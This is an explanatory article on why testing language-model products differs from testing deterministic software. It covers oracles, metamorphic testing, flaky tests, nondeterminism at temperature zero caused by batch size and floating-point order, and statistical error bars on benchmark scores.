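# Why testing a probabilistic AI system differs from testing deterministic software

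## How ordinary software is tested, and what changes with AI

Software testing means running a program under chosen conditions and comparing what it does with what it should do. Programmers developed most testing methods on deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input and state (whatever the program has kept from earlier). Many products now contain a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text and writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually choosing each one with some randomness. Companies test these products too, often with the same tools, but people disagree about how far the older methods apply to them.

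### Testing a sales-tax calculator

Suppose a shop needs a function, a small named piece of a program, that takes a price and a product category and returns the tax. The specification states what the function must do: charge 5% of the price, round to the nearest cent (half a cent rounds up), charge nothing on groceries, and reject a negative price. A test case pairs one input with the result the specification requires. Four test cases would be a reasonable start.

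| Price | Category | Required result | What the case checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20.00 | toys | $1.00 | an ordinary sale |
| $20.00 | groceries | $0.00 | the exemption |
| $4.50 | toys | $0.23 | rounding of half a cent |
| −$1.00 | toys | an error message | refusal of impossible prices |

The $4.50 case would catch a rounding error. Five per cent of $4.50 is 22.5 cents, and the built-in rounding function in the programming language Python rounds halves to the nearest even number. A programmer who relied on it would charge 22 cents instead of 23.

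A test oracle is whatever decides whether an output is right. For the calculator, it is the stored answer in the third column. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey of the field by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to work by William Howden in 1978. An oracle can also be a rule (the tax never exceeds the price), an obvious sign of trouble such as a crash, or a person who judges the output.

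Once the programmer has corrected the rounding, the team runs all four cases again. A regression test is a test rerun after a change to see whether something that worked has broken. If the law later exempts clothing, the same four cases will show whether the new rule has broken the old ones. Because the calculator is deterministic, if a case that passed before the change now fails, the new code caused the failure.

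Coverage measures how much of the program the tests have run. Statement coverage counts the lines that ran, and branch coverage counts the outcomes reached at each decision, such as "groceries" and "anything else". If every test uses a toy purchase, the grocery branch never runs, and the coverage figure shows the gap. Tests with high coverage can still miss faults. The three cases without the half cent together run every line of the calculator, but none of them detects the rounding fault.

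So far the tests have covered only verification, which checks whether the program conforms to its specification. Validation checks whether the program is fit for its use. The calculator could pass every test and still undercharge in a city with its own tax, because nobody included that tax in the specification. Such mistakes cause much of the harm in practice. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), a study of a radiotherapy machine that overdosed its patients, observed that most computer-related accidents had come from faulty requirements rather than faulty code.

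### The same input can give different outputs

The shop might add a chatbot, built on a language model, that answers customers' questions about tax. A tester asks whether a birthday cake counts as groceries and gets the right answer. If the tester asks again in the same words, the chatbot may phrase the answer differently or get it wrong.

If an AI system errs in one run out of ten, a single test will probably miss the fault. It is more useful to measure the error rate over many runs and report it with a confidence interval, which shows how uncertain the estimate is. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes correctness in such systems as "distributional rather than point-valued". The paper is about agents, which are language models that act in several steps through tools such as a browser or a database. Both the steps an agent takes and its final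 answer can vary between runs.

Regression tests are affected most. A test that passed yesterday may fail today because of the update, by chance, or because an outside service behaved differently, and Huo and colleagues point out that developers may be unable to tell which. Even reproducing the failure takes work, because someone must have recorded or controlled the random elements of the original run.

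### A small change of input can change behaviour

Sensitivity to wording is separate from randomness. A chatbot could answer one phrasing of the cake question correctly every time and another wrongly every time.

Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, isolated this effect by setting the temperature to zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token, and at zero it always takes the likeliest. They put multiple-choice questions and opinion-survey items to models from four families, altered each item in ways meant to preserve the task, and computed a consistency score:

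consistency = (number of variants that received the most common answer) ÷ (number of variants)

A question that gets the same answer in eight of ten variants scores 0.8. The average score was 0.913 when Kamal and colleagues paraphrased the instruction and 0.927 when they added spelling mistakes. It fell to about 0.8 when they changed the layout or the labels of the options, and to 0.407 when they changed the order of the options. The last figure may overstate the effect of reordering, because they explain how they translated substituted labels back into the original options but say less about how they matched answers after reordering. If they compared answers by letter, the same option would count as a different answer whenever its letter changed.

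*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians with five language models, all now old, on written patient cases. The physicians and models judged whether each patient should manage at home, see a clinician, or have a test or referral. On the original texts, OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%, with the physicians' own majority vote as the answer key. When the researchers made the patient's tone more colourful, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points.

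A rewrite might change the medical content as well as the tone, so the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority recommendation had not changed, averaging over changes of tone and of stated gender. In those cases, the physicians' accuracy shifted by 0.8 points, while GPT-4o lost 3.6 points and one of the smaller models lost 14.2. Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that two texts may differ medically even when the yes-or-no recommendation stays the same, but the gap between the physicians and the weaker models is too wide for that alone to explain.

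How much a prompt's wording and format still matter depends heavily on the model, the task and the scoring. The review *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites an older result in which accuracy differed by up to 76 points between formats with the same meaning. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) traced much of the reported sensitivity to rigid scoring, which marks a correct answer wrong when the model words it unexpectedly. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) found almost no effect on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. Under three very different styles of instruction, GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8% and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8% and 98.0%, and shuffling the answer options made no meaningful difference. Scores this high leave few questions on which an answer could flip, so the result is reassuring about exam questions but is weaker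 evidence about inputs such as a rambling message from a patient.

Choosing which inputs to test is harder for a language model than for the calculator. Testers can find the calculator's risky inputs, such as half cents, exemptions and negative numbers, in its specification. No such list exists for a language model, and code coverage does not help testers make one, because nearly every prompt runs through the same code and the model's behaviour depends on learned numbers. Researchers have tried counting the artificial neurons that a set of tests activates, but Marijan and Gotlieb (2022) report in *Software Testing for Machine Learning* that a network can remain vulnerable to trivial attacks even when the tests activate every neuron. For agents, Huo and colleagues find no widely accepted measure of when testing is sufficient.

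### Often there is no stored answer

The cake question has a right answer, but if the shop asks its chatbot to write an apology to an angry customer, thousands of different letters would work. No single entry in a table can serve as the oracle, and two competent people may disagree about which letters are acceptable.

Testers faced this difficulty, called the oracle problem, long before language models. People often write programs for scientific calculation and simulation because nobody knows the answer beforehand. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) note in *Machine Learning Testing* that some people call machine-learning systems "non-testable" for this reason, though their survey covers 144 papers on how to test them. One older remedy is to have several teams write programs to the same specification and compare the outputs. This is expensive, and Marijan and Gotlieb warn that the programs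 may share the same mistake. When no automatic check works, a person has to judge each output, which is slow and expensive. Barr and colleagues treat that expense as a research problem in its own right.

### Metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing checks a relation between outputs, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct output for any given input. T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed it in 1998. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) illustrates the idea with squaring. A tester who does not know the square of some long number still knows that the square of its negative must be the same. In the tax calculator, doubling the price must double the tax, give or take a cent for rounding, and a program can check that for a million prices without anyone working out the correct tax for any of them.

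The procedure begins with an ordinary input, which testers call the source. A program transforms it into a follow-up input, runs the system on both, and reports a failure if the outputs do not stand in the expected relation. In symbols, with f for the system under test:

if x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁, then f(x₁) = f(x₂)

Some relations require a difference instead. Adding a "not" to a statement, for example, should usually change the answer.

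Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, applied the method to GPT-4 and two other models. In one test, GPT-4 had to decide whether one sentence followed from another. It answered "neutral" (no clear connection) and then, after a paraphrase, "entailment" (the sentence did follow). "Neutral" was right, because the text described a man playing, and he could have been playing at home rather than performing. The test could reveal a fault without knowing the right answer, because GPT-4 had answered the same question in two different ways.

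The team collected 191 relations from earlier research, implemented 36 and ran about 560,000 tests. On average, 18% of the tests failed. People then inspected 937 of the failures and judged only about 60% to be real faults. In the others, for example, the paraphrase had changed the meaning or both outputs were acceptable. A raw failure rate from this method should therefore be reduced before anyone quotes it as an error rate.

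The method also misses some faults, since a model that gives the same wrong answer to both versions passes. Cho and colleagues found that tests with human-labelled answers detected more faults overall, although the metamorphic tests caught some that the labelled ones had missed. Terragni recommends running a set of relations whenever the model or its instructions change and watching whether the failure rate drifts, which is regression testing judged by a rate instead of a pass or fail. This doesn't show how to fix a failure, because the cause may lie in billions of learned numbers and not in a line of code that someone can correct.

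### The argument that software was always like this

In November 2024, Spring and Bawa, two officials at CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, argued in *AI Red Teaming* that AI systems are software, so testing them belongs within the established framework of software testing, evaluation, verification and validation, not in a separate discipline. They wrote that ordinary software has long endangered lives and had to cope with unexpected inputs, such as the slick roads and sudden pedestrians that a car's automated braking software must handle. They also maintained that software is "fundamentally probabilistic", the claim that bears most directly on the differences above.

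Their example of danger is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. They attribute the deaths to a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the order or timing of operations inside the program. Leveson and Turner reconstructed how the fault worked at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas. In March 1986 an operator typed "x" for X-ray, saw that she needed "e" for electron beam, and moved the cursor up to correct the entry. The screen showed the correction, but the machine had already begun to set its magnets, which took about eight seconds, and the software could miss an edit made in that time. As a result, parts of the machine were set for different treatments. The patient was due 180 rads. Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, and he died five months after the overdose.

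Engineers from AECL, the manufacturer, spent a day running tests and could not reproduce the error. The centre put the machine back into service on April 7. Four days later the same operator made the same quick correction, and a second patient received a fatal overdose. The hospital's physicist then worked with her until they found the missing condition, which was typing speed. An AECL engineer tried again but could not reproduce the error until the physicist told him to type fast.

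The Therac-25 contained no AI, but its malfunction seemed intermittent, as faults in a chatbot can. It was less clearly probabilistic, because timing was part of the input and the physicist could, with practice, produce the malfunction at will. Barr and colleagues define a test's stimulus broadly enough to include such timing. The accidents also had causes beyond the race condition. AECL had apparently done little testing of the software separately from the hardware, and its 1983 safety analysis excluded residual software errors. An earlier model, the Therac-20, contained the same error, but independent hardware circuits stopped the beam, so the fault only blew fuses.

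Spring and Bawa cite Rice's theorem, a result from the 1950s, as theoretical support. It establishes that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given property of behaviour, such as "never charges tax on groceries", if some programs have that property and others lack it. This supports the view that testers of ordinary software have never had certainty. But the theorem applies to fully deterministic programs and has nothing to do with chance. It also doesn't rule out a proof about one particular program, so a mathematician could prove the tax calculator correct.

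Their other examples come closer to the behaviour of language models. A 2021 flaw in NGINX, a popular web server, was an extreme case of sensitivity to small changes, because changing one or a few bytes of incoming data could give an attacker control of the machine. Cryptographic software uses randomness on purpose. Spring and Bawa do not discuss the lack of a stored answer to check outputs against, though ordinary testing has long faced the same problem and mentioning it would have helped their case.

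They concede that the tools and technical details differ and that AI's differences "require some adaptation", but they think none is large enough to justify a drastically different approach. They want new tools and benchmarks (fixed, shared sets of tasks for comparing systems) to be developed within the existing framework. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much a discipline can adapt and still count as the same discipline.

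### Flaky tests

Ordinary test suites provide further evidence for the CISA position. A flaky test both passes and fails on the same code, typically because of timing, a network fault or an unreliable outside component. In *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them*, Micco (2016) reported that about 1.5% of all test runs at Google gave a flaky result and that almost 16% of its tests were flaky to some degree. When a passing test began to fail, a flaky test was involved about 84% of the time. A newly failing regression test at Google was therefore already weak evidence that the latest change had broken something.

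In *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions*, Ge and Zhang (2026) studied builds, the automatic runs that assemble and test a program after a change, in 1,960 open-source Java projects. Leaving aside builds that had only been waiting for approval, they found 52,610 that developers had run more than once, and 67.73% of those changed their outcome with no change to the code. These flaky builds made up roughly 0.7% of all builds in the study. The true share is probably higher, since a flaky build that nobody reruns goes unnoticed.

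Programmers generally treat flakiness as a defect to remove or work around. Google's engineers rerun failing tests, quarantine the worst ones, and can mark a test as flaky so that it reports a failure only after failing three times in a row. Micco admits that this encourages people to ignore the problem. A language model's output usually varies by design, so the same workaround would hide failures that the tester needs to know about. If a chatbot answers wrongly in three runs out of ten, and the runs are independent, a test that requires three failures in a row will report a failure less than 3% of the time.

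## One prompt sent 1,000 times: why outputs vary

In principle, a tester can switch off a language model's randomness by setting the temperature to zero. Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) reports that the same prompt, sent 1,000 times at that setting, still produced 80 different texts.

### From scores to words

A model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. At each step it computes a score for every one of them. The software around the model converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and starts again, so each choice becomes part of the input for the next. The conversion depends on the temperature, T:

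probability of a token = e^(its score ÷ T) ÷ (the sum of e^(score ÷ T) over all tokens)

Suppose only three tokens are possible, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. At 0.5, they are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%, so a lower temperature makes the highest-scoring token more likely.

To pick a token, the software uses a pseudo-random number generator, a program that turns a starting number (the seed) into a sequence that looks random. The same seed always gives the same sequence. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that this step is therefore deterministic once the seed, the model, the text so far and the way the computer does its arithmetic are fixed.

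At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips the random draw and takes the token with the highest score. The seed no longer matters, and the same prompt should give the same text every time. But providers do not promise this, and Anthropic's *Glossary* for developers warns that even at temperature zero "the results will not be fully deterministic".

### The experiment

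Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 completions of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman", each 1,000 tokens long, using Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba. The completions included 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. If a tester had stored that text as the expected output, an exact comparison would have failed in the other 922 runs.

All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the place of Feynman's birth. At the 103rd, 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. The eight can account for at most eight of the 80 distinct texts, so the other 992 must have split into at least 72 different texts later.

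### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating point, a format that keeps a limited number of significant digits and records separately how large the number is. With three digits, 1,230 + 23.4 comes to 1,250, because the format has no room for the rest of 1,253.4. The order of a calculation can then change its result. Thinking Machines Lab gives this example, in which 1e20 means a 1 followed by twenty zeros:

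(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

In the first line, the computer would need 22 digits to store the sum in the brackets. It keeps about 16, so the 0.1 is lost before the subtraction. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains.

Language models are more exposed to these order-dependent rounding differences than most programs, because they usually run in low-precision number formats that save memory and time. The common format BF16 keeps only two or three decimal digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Just above 1, BF16 can represent numbers only in steps of about 0.008. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, their sum is more than half a step, so the total rounds up to about 1.008. If it adds them to 1 one at a time, each is less than half a step,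 so the total rounds back to 1 both times.

A token's score comes from a very large number of such additions. At temperature zero, a slight change in the score matters only if two tokens are nearly tied, but near ties are common. Yuan and colleagues show a case where "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. The software picks the higher-scoring token however small its lead, so the rest of the text builds on a different word in each run.

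### Other users change the order

Rounding explains how results can differ, but not why the same computer would add the same numbers in a different order. The usual explanation is that a graphics chip (GPU) splits the work among many cores, the cores finish in an unpredictable order, and the chip adds their results as they arrive. Thinking Machines Lab quotes a version of this explanation that also appears in the paper by Yuan and colleagues.

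Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two large tables of numbers on a GPU 1,000 times, with many cores working in parallel, and every result was identical to the last bit. This counts against the explanation that parallel processing alone makes outputs vary. Some GPU operations add numbers in whatever order they arrive, so their results can vary, but a model generating text typically uses none of them.

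The order of addition changes because the server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch varies. When the batch is large, there is enough work for each core to compute whole sums. When it is small, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds the subtotals. The same 1,000 numbers might go through one core in a single pass when the server is busy and through four cores, 250 each, when it is quiet, which changes the points at which the results are rounded.

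The size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The server as a whole is deterministic, since the same complete set of requests would produce the same outputs, but a single user controls only one request in the set. In ordinary testing terms, the other requests are part of the system's state, which the tester can neither see nor restore, whereas the physicist who investigated the Therac-25 could practise typing faster to reproduce its fault.

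Load is the main source of this variation but not the only one. Servers often save their work on the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt begins the same way. This reuse changes how many tokens the server processes at once, and therefore the order in which it adds numbers. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines this effect with requests sent one at a time, so that other users' requests could not interfere.

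### The fix and its cost

The remedy is to make the GPU's small programs, called kernels, batch-invariant, meaning that they add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For the hardest step, in which the model draws on the text so far, Thinking Machines Lab fixed the size of each piece instead of the number of pieces. A sum over 1,000 items is always split into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however busy the server is.

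With these kernels, all 1,000 completions of the Feynman prompt were identical. The result also supports the diagnosis, because some variation should have remained if cores finishing in random order had contributed to it.

The company measured how much determinism slowed a smaller model, using one GPU to produce 1,000 short texts. The standard software took 26 seconds, the first deterministic version took 55, and a version with improved kernels took 42, about 60% longer than the standard.

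The open-source serving programs vLLM and SGLang now include a deterministic mode, which the operator has to switch on. vLLM's mode is still in beta and works on certain chips, according to the documentation page *Batch Invariance*, which lists the models on which the developers have checked it. SGLang's mode, described in *Deterministic Inference*, also covers temperatures above zero, where the random draws repeat if the user supplies the same seed.

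Operators leave these modes off mainly because they slow inference. In LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), SGLang's developers measured an average slowdown of 34.35% and recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. The slowdown can also affect people who did not ask for deterministic output. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test with 11 simultaneous requests in which only one needed a deterministic answer. The whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and total output fell by 56%.

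Newer designs lose much less speed. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, kept the fast kernels and fixed only the settings the server uses to choose among them. On average, their median delay per token was within 12% of the standard software's, and their system ran 2.4 to 5.7 times as fast as the built-in deterministic modes. Some of the widest gaps came from overloaded servers with growing queues. The Chinese company DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels throughout its system, and its report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the loss of performance as minimal. The large slowdowns of 2025 therefore seem to reflect the engineering effort made so far more than a permanent limit.

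These guarantees hold only while the rest of the setup stays the same. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that batch-invariant kernels can give different results on a different type of GPU. Splitting a model over a different number of GPUs can also change the output.

Someone who tests a model through a provider's service has fewer options, because only the provider can switch on a deterministic mode. Often the tester cannot even set the temperature. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models taking an economics exam, found that OpenAI's service rejects the setting for its reasoning models (which write out intermediate steps before answering), while DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts the setting but it has no effect. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports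 the setting.

Losing control of temperature may matter less than it seems. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) repeated one measurement five times on each of ten models. Nine had no temperature setting. The tenth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ran at temperature zero, and its results were no more consistent than those of the others.

### How far accuracy moves

Different wording is harmless if the answer stays right, so a tester needs to know how often this variation changes a score. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic attempt to measure this in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*. They ran five models, including GPT-4o, ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed. On some tasks, the scores of the best and worst runs differed by 5 to 15 percentage points.

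For one model on college mathematics, Atil and colleagues also report a much larger gap, of about 70 points, between the share of questions answered correctly in at least one of ten runs (75%) and the share answered correctly in all ten (3%). No single run scored 75% or 3%. The models ran on other companies' servers, so the researchers could only guess at the cause of the variation. They suspected methods of speeding up the service, such as batching. When they ran one of the smaller models on their own GPUs without those methods, the variation disappeared.

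Yuan and colleagues controlled the conditions more closely. They ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (learned numbers) at temperature zero in 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. They tested each set-up in BF16, in another 16-bit format, and in FP32, which uses 32 bits and keeps about seven decimal digits. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points, on two sets of mathematics problems. Standard deviation measures how far results typically lie from their average.

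| Model | AIME 2024, BF16 | AIME 2024, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The 9.15-point deviation on AIME amounts to fewer than three problems, because the set has only 30 and each is worth 3.3 points. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's score varied by about one point. Reasoning models varied more on the AIME problems, as expected, because they write thousands of tokens before answering, with many near ties between possible next tokens.

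FP32 removed nearly all the variation. For the first model in the table, over 90% of the MATH500 answers diverged at some point under BF16, compared with only 2.2% under FP32. But FP32 doubles memory use and running time. As a compromise, Yuan and colleagues offer LayerCast, which stores the model in 16 bits and calculates in 32. It kept divergence below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than full FP32.

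Because each of the 12 runs used different hardware or a different batch size, these figures indicate how far two laboratories might disagree about the same model, not how much one laboratory's results would vary if it repeated a test. Three papers from late 2026 come closer to measuring that variation, all using GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems.

Xin and colleagues ran two larger models in the standard version of SGLang and changed only the load on the server, sending 8 problems at a time, then 64, then all 1,319 at once.

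| | Qwen3-30B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems on which the text changed | 790 | 484 |
| Problems on which the final answer changed | 33 | 16 |
| Lowest and highest accuracy | 93.71% and 94.01% | 94.62% and 94.92% |

For both models, the text changed on more than a third of the problems, but the final answer changed on at most 2.5%. Gains and losses mostly cancelled out, so the total score moved by only 0.3 points. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) similarly reports that 1.2% to 2.3% of outcomes changed, about equally in each direction, when a test was repeated at temperature zero with identical settings.

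Scores can vary more between runs when a model finds the problems harder. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), one unchanged instruction scored between 61.0% and 64.3% on GSM8K across runs under heavy and varied load, and up to 9.8% of the problems changed outcome between two runs. Under those conditions, if a developer edited the instruction, ran each version once and saw a three-point gain, they could not tell whether the edit had helped. Averaging over repeated runs reduces this uncertainty.

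A stable total does not rescue regression tests on single questions, since load alone changed 33 of Qwen3-30B's 1,319 answers.

### What repeatable output does not settle

A deterministic mode makes regression tests easier to interpret. Because server load no longer affects the output, a tester can replay a failure exactly and tell whether a change to the prompt or the model altered the answer. But even a small model update can reword many outputs, including good ones, so comparing outputs with stored text will still raise false alarms.

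For agents, the model is only one source of variation. Hydari and Iqbal note that fixing the random seed does not stop a web page or a database record from changing between runs.

Fixing the seed can also hide an error rate. Suppose the shop's chatbot gives a wrong answer about tax in one random draw out of ten. With a fixed seed and everything else unchanged, it will make the same draw every time, so 1,000 repetitions will all be right or all be wrong. To estimate how often customers get a wrong answer, the tester has to vary the seed.

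A repeatable answer can still be wrong. If the model had given Feynman's birthplace as Boston, the batch-invariant kernels could have produced 1,000 identical texts with that mistake. The kernels also guarantee the same output only for the same input. Kamal and colleagues found their inconsistent answers to reworded questions at temperature zero. A reworded question gives the model different numbers to add, so fixing the order of addition doesn't guarantee the same answer.

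## Error bars on a benchmark score

Even if a model always gave the same answer to the same question, its score would depend on which questions the test contained. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, proposed that developers treat an evaluation as an experiment on a sample and report its uncertainty, as other sciences do. He took the formulas from established statistics and the social sciences, but they were new to the evaluation of language models, where developers usually printed the highest score in bold without testing whether the lead could be due to chance.

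### Questions as a sample

Suppose the shop writes 500 questions about sales tax, asks its chatbot each one once, and marks 400 of the answers right, a score of 80%. The shop wants to know how often the chatbot will be right in general, not just on these questions, and another 500 questions would have given a slightly different score. Miller therefore treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of possible questions, and aims to estimate the average score over that population.

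The standard error measures how far a score from a sample of this size typically lies from the population average. When every answer is simply right or wrong, the formula is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share of right answers and n is the number of questions. The shop's standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500) = 0.0179, or 1.79 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so the result is 80% plus or minus 3.5 points. If many shops drew their own 500 questions from the same population and made the same calculation, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true average. Because n is under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many questions. A margin of one point would take about 6,150 questions.

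Few benchmarks are random samples of any larger set of questions. If the shop's staff made up the questions, the interval applies to other questions they might have made up, which may be easier or tidier than what customers type. The margin accounts only for chance in which questions were chosen, so it is best read as the minimum uncertainty in the score.

### Questions that belong together

The formula also counts each question as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose the shop's 500 questions were really 100 questions, each phrased in five ways. If the chatbot always got all five phrasings right or all five wrong, the shop would have 100 pieces of evidence instead of 500, and the margin would be 7.8 points. If the phrasings agreed only some of the time, the margin would fall between 3.5 and 7.8 points.

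Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which adds a term for questions in the same group:

(clustered error)² = (ordinary error)² + (1 ÷ n²) × the sum, over all pairs of questions in the same group, of (first score − average) × (second score − average)

The sum takes each pair in both orders. When two related questions both score above the average, or both below it, their product is positive and the error grows. If the questions in a group have nothing in common, the products tend to cancel and the ordinary formula returns. Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks, in points:

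| Benchmark | What links the questions | Ordinary error | Clustered error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | several questions about one passage | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H | several questions about one passage | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM | one problem in several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 |

DROP's 9,622 questions fall into only 588 groups, so the ordinary formula makes a model's score look three times as precise as it is. Miller concluded that the confidence intervals Meta published for its Llama 3 models on reading-comprehension tests were probably too narrow.

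### Comparing two models

The shop now tries a second model on the same 500 questions, and it gets 420 right, or 84%. If the two scores came from unrelated tests, the standard error of the difference would be the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. Using 1.79 points for both models (the second model's standard error is slightly smaller) would give 2.53 points and a margin of 5.0 points, so the four-point lead could be luck.

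But both models answered the same questions, and a question that is hard for one is often hard for the other. A paired comparison subtracts one model's score from the other's on each question before averaging, which changes the error to:

paired error = √(A² + B² − 2 × r × A × B)

A and B are the two standard errors, and r is the correlation between the models' scores on individual questions. It is 0 if one model's success on a question doesn't help predict the other's, and 1 if they always succeed and fail together. With a correlation of 0.5, the paired error is 1.79 points and the margin is 3.5, so luck no longer easily explains the four-point lead.

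With that correlation, both models would be right on about 373 questions and both wrong on about 53. Those questions affect the two scores equally, which makes the comparison more precise. The difference between the scores depends only on the other 74 questions, of which the new model alone would get 47 right and the old model alone would get 27.

Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language summary of Miller's paper, reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models on popular benchmarks. The shop's margin would be 4.1 points at a correlation of 0.3 and 2.7 points at 0.7. Pairing needs no extra runs, but it requires both models' results for each question.

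The shop could have worked out beforehand how many questions it needed. For one run per question, Miller's formula reduces to:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v ÷ d²

Here d is the smallest difference worth detecting, and v is the variance of the question-by-question differences, about 0.16 for the shop. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. Detecting a three-point difference would take about 1,400 questions. With 500 questions, the shop has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about five points, so it was somewhat lucky to get a clear result from a four-point lead. Miller's example uses less variable scores and gives 969 questions, which is why the advice is for new evaluations to contain at least 1,000.

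The top score on a leaderboard tends to be too high, because the model that ranks first is likely to have been lucky with the questions as well as good. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured this "winner's curse" on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software-engineering tasks on which 173 models had scores. Two models shared the lead with 79.2%. The researchers drew smaller random sets of tasks 5,000 times, ranked the models on each set, and recorded how far the winner's score on that set exceeded its score on all 500 tasks. After scaling that excess to the full benchmark, they estimated that the leaders' score was 0.9 points too high.

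The correction is small, but the leads between top models are small too. During 2025 the top score on this benchmark rose 13 times, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues place 13 models in a leading group whose order cannot be determined from the data. They checked their correction by ranking models on half of a benchmark's tasks and rescoring them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction cut the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. The bias comes from the sampling, not from developers tuning their models to the test, so keeping the questions secret does not remove it.

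### Why more runs stop helping

A language model may answer the same question differently in another run, for the reasons the Feynman experiment brought out. Miller therefore splits the score on a question into two parts, the average the model would reach over endless runs and a random part that changes each time. With K runs of each question, the variance (the square of the standard error) becomes:

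variance of the score = (variance between questions + variance between runs ÷ K) ÷ n

Variation between questions and variation between runs both add uncertainty to a benchmark score. More questions reduce both contributions, but more runs reduce only the second. A deterministic program gives the same result on every run, but its score on a random sample of inputs would still vary with the questions drawn. A good deal of what seems peculiar to AI testing therefore comes from testing on a sample.

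How much it helps to repeat each question depends on how the model's chance of success varies across questions. In Miller's illustration, that chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The variance between runs is then twice the variance between questions, and repeating each question indefinitely would make the interval 42% narrower than asking it once.

Real questions can be much more lopsided. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems, with an automatic judge deciding whether each program worked. On average, a model solved a problem all five times or failed it all five times in about 80% of cases, which left little for repetition to average out. They define a ceiling on what repetition can achieve:

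ceiling = 1 + (variance between runs ÷ variance between questions)

Dividing the variance of a single-run score by this ceiling gives the variance after unlimited runs. The median ceiling across models was 1.34, so unlimited runs would narrow the interval by 14% at the median and by 23% for the model that varied most.

If the shop's chatbot had the median ceiling, its options would look like this:

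| Questions | Runs of each | Total answers | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | ±3.5 |
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | ±3.3 |
| 500 | 5 | 2,500 | ±3.1 |
| 500 | unlimited | unlimited | ±3.0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | ±2.5 |
| 2,500 | 1 | 2,500 | ±1.6 |

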